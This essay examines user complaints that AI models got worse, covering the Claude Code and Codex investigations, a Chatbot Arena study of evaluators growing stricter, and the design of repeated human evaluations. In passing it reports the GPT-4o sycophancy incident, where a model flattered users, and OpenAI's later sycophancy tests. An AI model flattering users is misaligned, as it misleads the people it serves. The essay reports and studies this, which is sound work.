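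The last change, on 16 April, was an instruction in the system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and seen no regressions. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations while removing one line of the prompt at a time to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

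The 3% figure concerns an instruction that was live for only four days, so it can't measure the decline that people had been reporting since March. Anthropic also gave no margin of error and did not say how many evaluations it had run. Running more evaluations makes it more likely that one will show a drop by chance, although chance is a less likely explanation when the drop appears in two models.

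On 2 April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, posted an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to VentureBeat, she found that from February Claude had reasoned less, stopped early more often and started editing files before reading enough of them. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied that she had partly misread a change that hid the model's reasoning from the screen without reducing it. He suggested two other causes: the lower effort setting and a February change that let Opus 4.6 decide how much to reason. Laurenzo seems to have been right that behaviour had changed, but she may have been wrong about part of the reason. The faults that Anthropic later confirmed all date from March or April, so they do not explain any decline in February.

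Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and had later presented some of the changes as benefiting users. Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been transparent. It had begun investigating in early March, but neither its staff's use of Claude Code nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems.

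### From a complaint to a cause

Only the GPT-4o incident involved retraining. In the two Claude incidents, Anthropic had changed the system around the model but not its weights. Many users nevertheless concluded in all three cases that the model had got worse. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* quotes a statement from Anthropic's developer account that "the models themselves didn't regress", but this distinction matters little to a programmer whose assistant has lost track of its task.

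Complaints can thus be good evidence that something has changed but poor evidence of what changed. Many users suspected that Anthropic was secretly weakening its models to save computing power. They had some reason to, since the company had tightened usage limits at peak hours in late March and its new default made Claude reason less. Anthropic has repeatedly denied reducing quality to manage demand. Users can't check that denial from their conversations, because a deliberate reduction and an accidental fault could produce the same bad answer.

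Specific complaints make a fault much easier to locate than vague ones do. Thai characters in the middle of an English sentence point to a problem in text generation, and memory loss after a long break points to the handling of old sessions, but "it feels dumber" could refer to almost anything. Anthropic said it was able to find the Claude Code faults because people had sent feedback through the tool or posted specific, reproducible examples.

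Measurements from outside the company could not show which of Anthropic's changes had caused harm either. Nolan reported that the security firm TrustedSec had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Another firm, Veracode, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, against 51% for the older Opus 4.1. The results are compatible because TrustedSec tracked a mixture of defects, security problems and task completion, while Veracode compared different models on security alone.

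### The false alarms that nobody publishes

These incidents are a selected sample, because companies have good reason to explain a fault that angered customers and much less reason to publish a long report saying the customers were mistaken. When users complained in the second half of 2023 that GPT-4 had become "dumber", OpenAI simply denied having made significant changes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.

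An invented example shows how much this selection could matter. Suppose a company releases 100 updates, five of them with serious faults. Complaints surge after four of the faulty updates and after 19 of the 95 sound ones, so only 4 of the 23 surges, about 17%, follow a faulty update. If the company publishes only the investigations that find a serious fault, the public record will contain four surges, all after faulty updates, and a surge in complaints will seem to be a sure sign of a fault.

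Users readily complain about new models. The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) collected complaints about Claude Fable 5.1 from the forum Hacker News, along with comments defending it, within about a day of the model's release. Such early reactions may reflect a real regression, unfamiliar behaviour or rising standards among users, and nobody has published figures on how often each is the cause.

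The dispute over Claude Code included a fairly clear false alarm. On 12 April 2026 BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark of how often models make things up, announced that the accuracy of Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and called this proof that Anthropic had weakened it. The software researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the earlier run used six tasks and the later one used 30. VentureBeat reported that the score on the six tasks common to both had dropped by only 2.2 points, and most of that drop came from a single result that nobody had repeated. Users were right that Claude Code had problems, but this widely shared comparison did not show them.

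In autumn 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team investigated and found no conclusive large issue behind the reported decline. The team's main product metrics had shown no sign of trouble when the investigation began. For a week, a dedicated group worked only on proposing possible causes and testing them one by one. The team triaged more than 100 user reports a day, traced problem conversations to the exact hardware that had served them, and reran evaluations on successive releases of the software.

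They did find small faults. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make answers switch language mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Usage had also changed. More sessions were long enough for Codex to replace the conversation with a summary, and accuracy fell with each summary. Users were also connecting more external tools. Both changes belong to the difficulty term in the equation for an observed score.

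*Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an account by Fitch, an outside developer, describes a fault that OpenAI shipped on 1 October 2025 and had not fixed when the team published its findings on 31 October. The fault could change the environment in which Codex ran other programs, with no obvious error message. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with instructions for reproducing it, and a fix followed the next day. He does not establish how many users the fault affected, and it can't explain complaints from before October. Still, the team's failure to find a large fault in a week of full-time searching did not establish that there was no fault.

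### What the companies promised and what followed

After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI said that testers' concerns about a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, could now block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

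There is later evidence that OpenAI kept some of its promises. The system card for GPT-5, a safety report that OpenAI published with the model in August 2025, lists less sycophancy among the model's main improvements. For the October update to ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI created new evaluation sets and published a comparison with the version of 15 August. By then users could also choose among several personalities, as OpenAI had promised. These documents do not show whether an uneasy tester can now stop an update that users like. Commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

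In September 2025, Anthropic promised to develop more sensitive evaluations, run them continuously on its live systems and build better tools for investigating user feedback. When complaints returned in 2026, it said it could immediately confirm that the API and the systems running its models were unaffected. This may mean its server monitoring had improved, but the new faults were in Claude Code, outside those systems.

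Its second set of promises therefore concerned the product. Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and would put any change that might reduce intelligence through a trial period before releasing it gradually. It also planned to improve its automated code review. When given all the relevant code in a retrospective test, Opus 4.7 found the error that had erased Claude's reasoning, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, though one known error is too few to estimate how many others the review would miss or how often it would raise a false alarm.

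Anthropic also wanted more of its staff to use the exact version of Claude Code that the public uses. OpenAI's Codex team had already moved all internal use to its customers' setup during the 2025 investigation. Using the same setup removes one reason employees may miss problems that customers see, but employees' computers can still differ from customers'. The Codex fault that Fitch reported appeared only in release builds on machines with certain configurations, and it lasted more than two months after OpenAI's switch.

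## How evaluators' standards change while the model stays the same

When users said that Codex had got worse, its engineers searched the product for a fault. They could not easily check whether the users had become harder to please. Checking this requires people to judge an unchanged model over many months without knowing which model it is. Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, collected such judgements more or less by accident.

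Visitors to Arena type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, A and B, and vote that A is better, B is better, they tie, or both are bad. They learn the models' names only after voting. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed the votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They excluded 23 models whose names could have referred to changing versions and kept 106 frozen ones, which were either dated releases or published weights. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models. Choosing A or B is a relative verdict and "both are bad" is an absolute one, so the same votes show how each kind of verdict changed.

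### A bar that neither answer reaches

Chen, Zheng and Zhu describe a vote with a simple model. The voter sees answers of perceived quality *q*ₐ and *q*ᵦ and has a threshold *r*, the quality an answer must reach to be acceptable. The vote is

**"both are bad" if max(*q*ₐ, *q*ᵦ) < *r*.**

Suppose a voter rejects both answers when neither meets their threshold, and otherwise chooses the better one. The voter would privately give A six out of ten and B seven. With a threshold of five, they choose B. With a threshold of eight, they reject both, although B is still the better answer.

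Voters can therefore reject the same two models more often because *r* rises, or because they read more closely and notice more flaws, which lowers *q*. Both are changes in the evaluator, and the researchers call a voter "pickier" in either case because they cannot tell from a vote which one happened. Rejections can also become more common because the answers are worse, for instance because people ask harder questions.

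Arena kept adding strong models and retiring weak ones, so a plain monthly average would mix changes in the voters with changes in the models. The researchers avoided this by comparing each pair only with itself:

**chance of "both are bad" = the pair's own usual level + *β* × months elapsed.**

Pairs of weak models have a higher usual level than pairs of strong models, but this difference does not affect *β*, which depends only on how verdicts on the same pair changed.

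The estimate of *β* was 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18, on an average rejection rate of 17.1%. Voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024, and the typical vote concerned a pair that Arena had shown for only about two months, so the long trend combines many short, overlapping ones. A more direct comparison comes from the fourteen pairs that received at least 50 votes both in May–October 2023 and in February–August 2024. The rejection rate rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall, or about 1.5 points a month. Among the few pairs with at least six months of votes, it rose by 1.1 points a month. All three estimates show a rise, but its size depends on the pairs used.

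Meanwhile, the models on Arena got much better. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet across all battles, including those with models that could change, voters rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Anyone tracking only that rate would have seen no improvement.

### The ranking held in 2024, but not in 2023

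The extra rejections replaced votes for one answer or the other, while ties stayed level. The stronger model won about two-thirds of the votes that picked a winner, and this share had a trend of 0.00 points a month in 2024. Over the 7.4 months of 2024 in the data, the share's total change had a 95% interval of −1.9 to +1.9 points, while rejections rose by about 14 points.

The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed stable, even though a higher threshold removes some comparisons from those votes. If the removed comparisons had mostly been easy wins for the stronger model, its share of the rest would have fallen. Either they resembled the remaining ones or several changes cancelled out. Because the share is an average over many pairs, individual pairs could also have moved in opposite directions.

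Relative verdicts did shift in 2023. In the first months, the stronger model's share fell as much as 9.4 points below its May level. From December onwards, it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level. Few people voted in the early months, and they voted on a small set of models, so the fall may be weak evidence about voters in general. But the claim that relative verdicts are stable rests mainly on data from December 2023 to August 2024.

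### Harder prompts, altered servers and new voters

Chen, Zheng and Zhu repeated the estimate in many ways to see whether something other than the voters' standards could explain the rise. All 28 versions in their main set of checks gave a positive trend, and the trend was statistically significant in 27. The table below shows some of these versions, along with separate estimates that follow individual voters.

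| Possible cause | Votes or comparison used | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|---|
| (main estimate) | All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Harder prompts | Adjusted for language, code, mathematics and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Harder prompts | Easy English prompts with a single reply | 1.30 |
| Serving changes | Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Serving changes | Models whose answers kept the same length | 1.16 |
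| Changes to the website | Only the periods between changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Different voters | The same voter over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Different voters | The same voter on the same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 |

Harder prompts are the most serious rival explanation, because the public log does not contain the text of the prompts. It does include seven difficulty tags, such as complexity and domain knowledge, which a language model assigned by the same written criteria throughout the period. But the tags are coarse, so a request to write a short sorting program and a request to find a subtle error in a long one could receive the same tags. A better test would use identical prompts. The closest available substitute was votes on prompts that the log marks as recurring often. Scores on these prompts rose by 1.61 points a month, but with a standard error of 0.96, this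 is compatible with no rise.

The researchers also calculated how strong the influence of unrecorded prompt features would have to be to explain the whole trend. Their main estimate is 36 times that of the recorded features, but this assumes that a complete description of the prompts would explain only 2.6% of the variation in votes, when the recorded features already explain 2.0%. If a complete description could explain 10%, the multiple falls to 2.7, which still favours the voters as the cause, but much less strongly.

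Serving changes are a problem because a dated model can receive a new system prompt or a new limit on answer length. The researchers checked for such changes by looking at answer length. Only eight of the 40 models passed their stability test, and among pairs of those eight the rise was smaller but still clear. The test would miss a serving change that altered quality but not length. However, it seems unlikely that separate companies and the hosts of published weights would all have made their models worse at a similar pace.

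The website's programmers changed the voting page 56 times during the period. At the eleven largest changes, rejections rose or fell by 1.6 points on average, the same as at dates the researchers picked for comparison. On 7 August 2024, daily traffic rose by almost a third and rejections of frozen pairs jumped by an estimated 8.7 points. New voters or a new kind of prompt are likelier causes than thousands of people raising their standards overnight. Leaving out that week, the last in the data, lowers the main estimate only to 1.56. Still, the jump shows that the share of rejections can change sharply for reasons that aren't recorded in the log.

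Rejections also rose among 24,508 returning voters, each compared with their own earlier votes, so the increase was not only due to sceptics replacing enthusiasts. Newcomers contributed too. For each month later that a person joined, their first recorded vote on a given pair was 1.25 points more likely to be a rejection. These newcomers had no recorded history on Arena, so they presumably arrived with a higher standard.

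Arena identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be a family or an office, and a person who uses two networks may count as two. Returning voters made up only 6% of the addresses, although they cast 29% of the votes. They may also have learned to ask harder questions. Adjusting for the recorded prompt features barely changed the result for the same voter on the same pair, from 2.30 to 2.24 points, but those features are the same coarse tags.

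Chen, Zheng and Zhu attribute to voters the part of the rise that remained after they removed the causes they could measure. Nobody measured the voters' standards directly. A rising standard is the most plausible explanation for most of the remainder, because many separate checks support it, but the exact share is uncertain.

### What might raise the standard

One explanation is that people judge a model against all the AI they have used, so each better model makes the old ones look worse. Psychologists call a reference point formed by past experience an adaptation level. The Arena data fit this idea but do not establish it, because the average strength of the models on the site rose almost in a straight line with time. Anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit equally well.

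Arena, not the voter, chose the models in each battle, so the researchers could also test whether seeing a strong model made voters harsher in their next vote, and they found that it did not. If experience of better models does raise voters' standards, it seems to do so slowly, over many encounters. The data end in August 2024, so they can't show whether standards kept rising with the much stronger models released since.

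### Removing the shared part of the drift

A frozen model can be used to measure evaluator drift, the change over time in how people judge the same answer. Chen, Zheng and Zhu did this with 18 frozen models that had many votes. Rejections rose significantly for 17 of them, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. A company that tracked each model separately would have concluded that 17 unchanged models had got worse.

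For each model, the researchers estimated the monthly change in rejections from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted this change from the model's own results. The correction removed about 86% of the average trend, leaving 0.19 points a month. Three models still showed a significant rise, and one now showed a significant fall.

This success does not show that the evaluators were the cause, because the correction would also remove the effect of harder prompts if they lowered every model's scores equally. This is an advantage for someone who wants to know whether one model has changed, because the correction removes any effect shared equally by all the models without anyone having to identify its cause.

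### Old synthetic voices in new company

Researchers in speech synthesis, the production of artificial voices, met a similar problem earlier. Their evidence avoids some of Arena's difficulties because a saved recording stays the same and nobody has to write a prompt. The usual measure is the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings on a scale such as 1 to 5. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) took the best system of each older technology from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, a contest between speech synthesisers. They had listeners rate these systems alongside four modern ones. The old systems scored one point lower than they had in 2013.

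Being rated alongside better voices in the new test could have lowered the old voices' scores, even if listeners' expectations had not risen over nine years. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) examined this effect in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*. They began with ratings of 187 systems, some of which were recordings of human speech, and ran four new tests, each limited to roughly the better half of the systems in the one before. The last contained only the top eleven. Nobody had given any of those eleven the lowest rating in the original test, but many listeners did in the last one, and one system from 2011 lost 1.28 points. People tend to use the whole scale whatever they hear, a habit known as range-equalizing bias.

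The original ratings came from Cooper and Yamagishi's *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (2021), whose listeners were native speakers of Japanese. Both new tests used native speakers of English, so part of the fall in ratings may reflect the change of listeners. The 2011 system lost 0.89 points in the new test with 23 systems and 1.28 in the one with eleven. Since both groups of listeners spoke English, being rated alongside better systems may alone have lowered its score by about 0.4 points between those two tests.

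As on Arena, the order of the systems was generally more stable than their scores. The 2021 project mixed old recordings from many contests into one test. Within each contest, the correlation between new and original scores was at least 0.91, although in one contest the typical difference between them was 0.77 points. The old systems also kept their ranking in Le Maguer and colleagues' test. But the order is less reliable among systems of similar quality. For the top eleven, the rank correlation between the original test and the narrowest one was only 0.31. Pairs that had differed significantly at first kept their order, so most of the reshuffling involved differences that were never well established.

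These results also show a weakness in using a frozen reference to correct scores. In the narrower tests, the lowest-ranked systems lost the most and the best ones hardly moved. Suppose a company adds an excellent new version to its study, and the old reference drops by half a point because evaluators now compare it with the new version. If the company assumes that evaluators have become stricter overall and adds half a point to every score, it will overrate the new version, whose score the comparison did not lower. Arena's correction worked well on average, but it covered a large and varied collection of pairs.

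*Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) recommends that researchers include rival systems in their own listening tests instead of citing scores from other people's tests. Cooper and Yamagishi point out, for example, that the published scores of Tacotron 2, a well-known synthesiser, fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. The studies used different listeners, sentences, training data and rating-scale steps, so the decline doesn't measure how far expectations rose. *Hot topics in speech synthesis evaluation* (2025), by Bailly, André and colleagues, treats it as established that such scores are sensitive to context.

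### Examiners can become kinder

Standards can also fall. In *Communal factors in rater severity and consistency over time*, Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou (2024) studied 104 examiners and 59,899 candidates in a national test of spoken Finnish for second-language speakers from 2009 to 2019. They found that the examiners as a group had become somewhat more lenient.

To separate strict examiners from weak candidates, they used a statistical method called the many-facet Rasch model. In a simple form, it makes the odds of receiving the higher of two neighbouring grades depend on

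**candidate's ability − task difficulty − examiner's severity − a constant for that step between grades.**

Researchers can't tell from a single examiner's mark how much reflects the examiner's severity and how much reflects the candidate's ability. To estimate the two, they need connections in the data, such as several examiners marking the same candidate or one examiner marking many candidates. Arena's frozen models similarly connect data from different months.

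The Finnish examiners' standards moved in the opposite direction from those of Arena's voters, possibly because the examiners were trained, used a shared scale, and assessed people rather than a rapidly improving type of product. Their marking also depended on who the lead examiner was and whether they worked and trained on site or remotely. A company that changes its rating team's supervisor or instructions at the same time as its model may therefore mistake the effect of one change for that of the other.

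A group's average severity can also stay stable while the severity of individual evaluators changes. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020), which studied a national writing exam in English as a foreign language from 2002 to 2014, found that individual examiners' severity and consistency were not stable from year to year. Predicting an examiner's behaviour from past results was difficult, though not impossible. A severity estimate from an evaluator's first month is therefore a poor basis for correcting their ratings a year later.

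Severity can also shift within a single exam. In some clinical exams, medical students move between stations and perform a task at each while an examiner scores them. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* reports an experiment that placed identical filmed performances early or late in the examiners' sequence. The late showings received 1.3 points less, a difference of 6.2% that the students could not have caused, since the films were the same. The study did not find that the standard of the performances just before a film affected its marks, which agrees with the result for consecutive Arena votes. *DRIFT happens, sometimes*, which uses ordinary scores from another clinical exam, also reports an apparent advantage for candidates whom examiners scored early.

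### Severity, criteria and attention

Evaluators on Arena seem to have changed mainly in severity, meaning how good an answer must be before they accept it. Evaluators can also change their criteria (the qualities they look for) or their attention (how carefully they look).

Evaluators can change their criteria as they grade, much as teachers adjust a marking scheme after seeing students' common mistakes. In *Who Validates the Validators* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched developers write criteria for grading the output of language models. The developers rapidly revised their criteria while grading, because reading the outputs helped them work out what they wanted. They call this criteria drift, and it means that an evaluator may grade the first outputs in a batch by different criteria from the last.

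Evaluators' criteria are more likely to drift when a new model version arrives, because it produces answers and faults that nobody had seen when writing the old criteria. An evaluator may not care about unnecessary warnings until a version starts adding them to every answer. Shankar and colleagues suggest that users may then need to grade again or reconsider their criteria. They also say that criteria might have settled if participants had graded for an hour or two, but their study was too short to test this. Criteria that settle while people grade one version may still change when they grade the next.

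A change in criteria can reverse a preference between the same two answers, whereas a stricter threshold cannot. Suppose answer A scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for brevity, while answer B scores 6 and 9. An evaluator who gives brevity 20% of the weight prefers A, by 7.2 to 6.6. An equally strict evaluator who gives it 40% prefers B, by 7.2 to 6.4.

A loss of attention has a different effect: it pushes choices towards a coin toss. If an attentive evaluator picks the stronger answer with probability *p*, and someone pays attention on a fraction *a* of occasions and otherwise picks at random, the stronger answer wins with probability

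½ + *a*(*p* − ½).

With *p* = 0.7, a drop in attention from 100% to 80% reduces the stronger answer's share from 70% to 66%. By this calculation, the steady ranking on Arena suggests that voters did not become much less attentive in 2024. A fall of 1.9 points, the largest within the 95% interval, would mean that they had become about 12% less attentive.

Paid evaluators who work through long batches may be more likely to change their standards. Finkelstein, Camp and Clark (2023), in *Importance of Human Factors in Text-To-Speech Evaluations*, found that individual raters' behaviour changed over time in ways that the usual margin of error does not account for. Giving each rater fewer tasks made the results more reproducible at no extra cost. Their abstract does not single out fatigue, and assigning fewer tasks per rater also spreads the work over more people, which would help even without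 fatigue.

It is hard to establish that evaluators have become less careful, because an apparent decline can come from how their work is checked. In *Marking consistency over time*, Pinot de Moira and colleagues set out to test a belief among senior staff that examiners mark less accurately towards the end of a two-to-three-week marking period. The researchers noted that supervisors short of time concentrate on the examiners who worry them most. By the end, supervisors are mainly checking the worst markers, so accuracy may seem to decline even if every examiner marks as well as before.

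Evaluators can also become more attentive, which is easily confused with becoming more severe, because an evaluator who notices more flaws rejects more answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu propose using answers with known flaws to distinguish the two. If evaluators notice more of the flaws than they did a year earlier, they are reading more closely. If they notice the same flaws but accept fewer of the answers, their threshold for accepting an answer has risen.

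## How to design a human evaluation that is repeated with every update

The equation for an observed score, *Yₜ* = *Qₜ* + *Sₜ* + *Dₜ* + *εₜ*, can serve as a plan for a repeated evaluation. To learn how the quality of its model, *Q*, changes with each update, a company must hold constant, measure or average out the evaluators' standard *S*, the difficulty of the prompts *D* and chance *ε*. Many of the methods for doing this come from machine translation and educational testing, where people have long had to compare scores across years.

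### Three versions in every round

In each round, evaluators judge answers from the new version, its predecessor and a frozen reference, which is either an old model that still runs or a stored set of its answers. They judge all three within the same few days, without knowing which version wrote which answer. Evaluators' standards can shift between rounds, and this design applies the same standard to all three. Scores saved from the last round can't replace new judgements of the predecessor, because they reflect the standard evaluators held then.

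Comparing an update with its predecessor shows what the latest update did, and comparing it with the frozen reference shows how much the model has changed in total. Suppose evaluators prefer each of ten successive updates to the one before it 49% of the time. No single comparison would cause alarm, but by the Bradley–Terry formula, the tenth update would win only about 40% of its comparisons with the starting version.

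Raters should see the answers in random order, because they can become stricter or more lenient within a sitting. The examiners in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* gave the same films lower marks late in a sequence. Shuffling keeps such an effect from falling mainly on one version, though it does not remove it.

It also matters which evaluator judges which answers. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, with three translators for every document. They sampled from these ratings to simulate many smaller studies and checked how often a repeat agreed with the original. Their measure, stable ranking probability, is the share of pairs of studies in which every significant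 difference in one has the same direction in the other. If system A is significantly better than B in the original, and C is significantly better than D, the repeat must also rank A above B and C above D, but those differences need not be significant.

For English–German, this probability was roughly twice as high when one translator judged all the systems' versions of the same document as when the researchers assigned translations without restriction. Having one person judge every version prevents a lenient evaluator from raising one system's score by happening to get most of its output. For a model update, the same person should therefore judge all three versions' answers to a prompt.

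Riley and colleagues also found that rating *n* documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice each. Their advice to divide the work equally among evaluators has weaker support, because the English–German data supported it but the English–Chinese data suggested the opposite. They weakly recommend z-scores, which give every evaluator's ratings the same average and spread. This is risky across updates, because if everything an evaluator sees improves between rounds, z-scores calculated within each round remove that improvement along with the effect of the evaluator's severity.

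Riley and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from experts in one field and concern rankings, which can be stable but wrong. *STABLEVAL* (2026) pursues the same goal for AI agents. It estimates each annotator's reliability, carries the remaining uncertainty into the scores, and aims for a ranking that changes little when researchers leave out some annotators. Neither approach can show whether the whole group of evaluators has become stricter since the last update, so the frozen reference is still necessary.

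### Subtracting the shared drift

Suppose a company records how often evaluators reject an answer as unacceptable, and gets these invented results:

| | First round | Three months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live model | 15.0% | 21.0% | +6.0 points |
| Frozen reference | 16.0% | 21.1% | +5.1 points |
| Left for the live model | | | +0.9 points |

The reference model has not changed, so its *Q* is constant. Apart from chance, the 5.1-point rise in its rejection rate must come from stricter evaluators or harder prompts. If those affected the live model equally, they also account for 5.1 points of its 6.0-point rise. Only the remaining 0.9 points could come from a change in the live model, and with a small sample that difference could easily be chance.

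The calculation assumes that evaluator drift affects both models equally. On Arena this was nearly true on average, though a few models still showed their own trend after the correction. The assumption would fail if evaluators had become impatient with long answers and only the live model wrote them. The change in evaluators' taste would then appear in the corrected results as a change in the model.

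The company should still keep the uncorrected figure. Chen, Zheng and Zhu, who ran the Arena analysis, recommend reporting it alongside the corrected one, because users' needs may really have risen. The reference accounts for the 5.1-point rise in rejections, but the people who rejected those answers were still dissatisfied.

### Old prompts and fresh ones

Repeating a fixed core of prompts in every round keeps *D* constant. But prompts go out of date, and they can leak into the training data. Continual retraining makes leaks more likely, because an evaluator's session may become training data unless the company excludes it. Each round therefore also needs fresh prompts from recent use.

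Fresh prompts may be harder or easier than the old ones, but a frozen model can measure the difference. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014), in *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?*, compared the best translation systems of 2007 and 2012, which had translated different test sets. The researchers had one current system translate both sets, and asked crowd workers to rate all the translations on a 100-point scale. Averaged over seven language pairs, the current system's fluency score was 5.9 points lower on the 2012 set, so that set was harder. The best 2012 systems had scored 4.5 points higher than those of 2007 in spite of this, which gives

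**estimated gain = 4.5 + 5.9 = 10.4 points.**

For adequacy, meaning how well a translation preserves the sense, the gain was 2.0 + 8.3 = 10.3 points. Without the correction, four-fifths of that gain would have been missed. The method assumes that harder text lowers every system's score by the same number of points, but a strong system may lose fewer points than a weak one.

A company can do the same by having its frozen model answer both the core and the fresh prompts. Stored answers can't cover the fresh prompts, but they measure *S* more cleanly because no serving change can alter them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest fixed pairs of prompt and answer as a stricter anchor, because they also keep the task the same, while a frozen model still receives new prompts. It is best to use both a frozen model and fixed pairs.

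Using both core and fresh prompts also helps to detect training on the test. If the live model's lead over the frozen one grows by six points on the core prompts but only one point on the fresh prompts, the core prompts have probably leaked into the training data, unless the fresh prompts happen to cover topics that the update did not improve.

An evaluation that repeats its prompts also needs to have the old answers judged again. Liao and colleagues, in *Equating a Mixed-Format Test*, used repeated exam questions to put two versions of a test on one scale. The error was large when the repeated questions included written answers that nobody had marked again. Using one scorer to re-mark them gave similar results to using two. Testers call re-marking old answers in this way trend scoring, and Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, describe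 it as common practice for questions that appear on more than one occasion.

The stored answers should be a random sample. If a company keeps the 100 answers that its evaluators scored highest, some of those scores will have been high by chance and will fall next time, even if nobody has become stricter. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) shows that how testers select old answers can distort the usual statistics of agreement and change. Reweighting the results corrects the expected values, but the usual significance tests may still be unreliable.

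### Who sits on the panel

A company can ask the same people every time, recruit new ones, or replace part of the panel in each round. Survey researchers face the same choice when they follow a population over years.

| Panel | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Same evaluators every round | Each person's change is visible, and stable differences in severity cancel out | Evaluators remember earlier answers, tire of the work or get used to the model's habits, and some leave |
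| New evaluators every round | Nobody remembers earlier rounds or is tired of them | A stricter group looks like a worse model, and training starts again each time |
| Rotating panel with overlap | Continuing members connect the rounds, and newcomers show what experience does to the others | The work is harder to organise and analyse |

Survey researchers use the term panel conditioning when taking part in a survey changes people's later answers. Something similar may happen on Arena. Among people voting in the same calendar month, those with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 percentage points more likely to reject both answers than those with fewer. This may be because experience made them harsher or because harsher people are more inclined to keep voting.

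Drop-out can cause apparent drift even when no evaluator becomes stricter or more lenient. For example, if ten lenient evaluators each reject 10% of answers and ten strict ones each reject 30%, the average rejection rate is 20%. If five of the lenient evaluators leave, the average rises to 23.3%. Comparing only the people present in both rounds removes this error.

Retaining people also reduces *ε*. Suppose that evaluators' personal averages have variance σ² in each round, that the same person's averages in two rounds have correlation ρ, and that a share λ of an *n*-person panel stays on. The variance of the change between rounds is then

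**(2σ²/*n*)(1 − λρ).**

With ρ = 0.6, keeping half the panel cuts this variance by 30%, and keeping everyone cuts it by 60%. The benefit is smaller if each evaluator also judges the frozen reference, because subtracting the reference's score already removes much of the effect of that evaluator's severity.

Official surveys often use a rotating panel. The US Current Population Survey interviews a household for four months, pauses for eight, then interviews it for four more, so three-quarters of the sample carries over from month to month. Riley and colleagues assigned their seven English–German translators to batches of documents in overlapping groups of three (ABC, BCD, CDE and so on). The same pattern would also suit successive updates. Each round would keep two of the previous three evaluators, and nobody would serve more than three rounds in a row.

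Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, show how a change in the panel can hide a rise in scores. They studied an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruiting firm micro1. Three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings between March and August 2026. One scored part of every batch, and another joined in May and scored about half of each batch from then on. On the same batches, the newcomer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower. The raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, but the rise was 0.102 a month after the researchers adjusted for each reviewer's severity. The scores of the reviewer who took part throughout needed no such adjustment and rose by 0.124 a month.

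Zhang and Esposito conclude that two reviewers should score a portion of every batch and that at least one reviewer should take part in all of them. This is compatible with the finding that one rating per item is most efficient, because only a portion of the items needs a second rating. But overlap can reveal only differences between reviewers. If both reviewers had become more lenient together, the agent would have seemed to improve, and the study had no frozen agent to rule this out.

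### What evaluators record

Evaluators should say which of two answers is better and, separately, whether each is acceptable. Arena let voters give only one of these judgements, so a vote of "both are bad" doesn't show which answer was less bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu propose asking both questions every time.

Graham and colleagues preferred absolute verdicts for tracking progress over years, because a relative verdict does not show how much better the winner is and a system can gain from weak opponents. They collected all their ratings in one experiment, so a rise in raters' standards over the years, which Arena's rising rejections seem to reflect, could not affect their comparison. When ratings are collected in separate rounds, including a frozen reference in every round gives absolute verdicts similar protection. Evaluators should collect some of these verdicts on answers shown alone, before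 the side-by-side comparison, since an answer may look worse beside a better one.

The wording of a question affects how much evaluators differ in severity. Their scores are more comparable when they report whether something happened than when they judge a matter of degree. In the interview study, the two main reviewers agreed on whether the video had frozen, but were 1.40 standard deviations apart on latency, where they had to judge how long a pause was too long.

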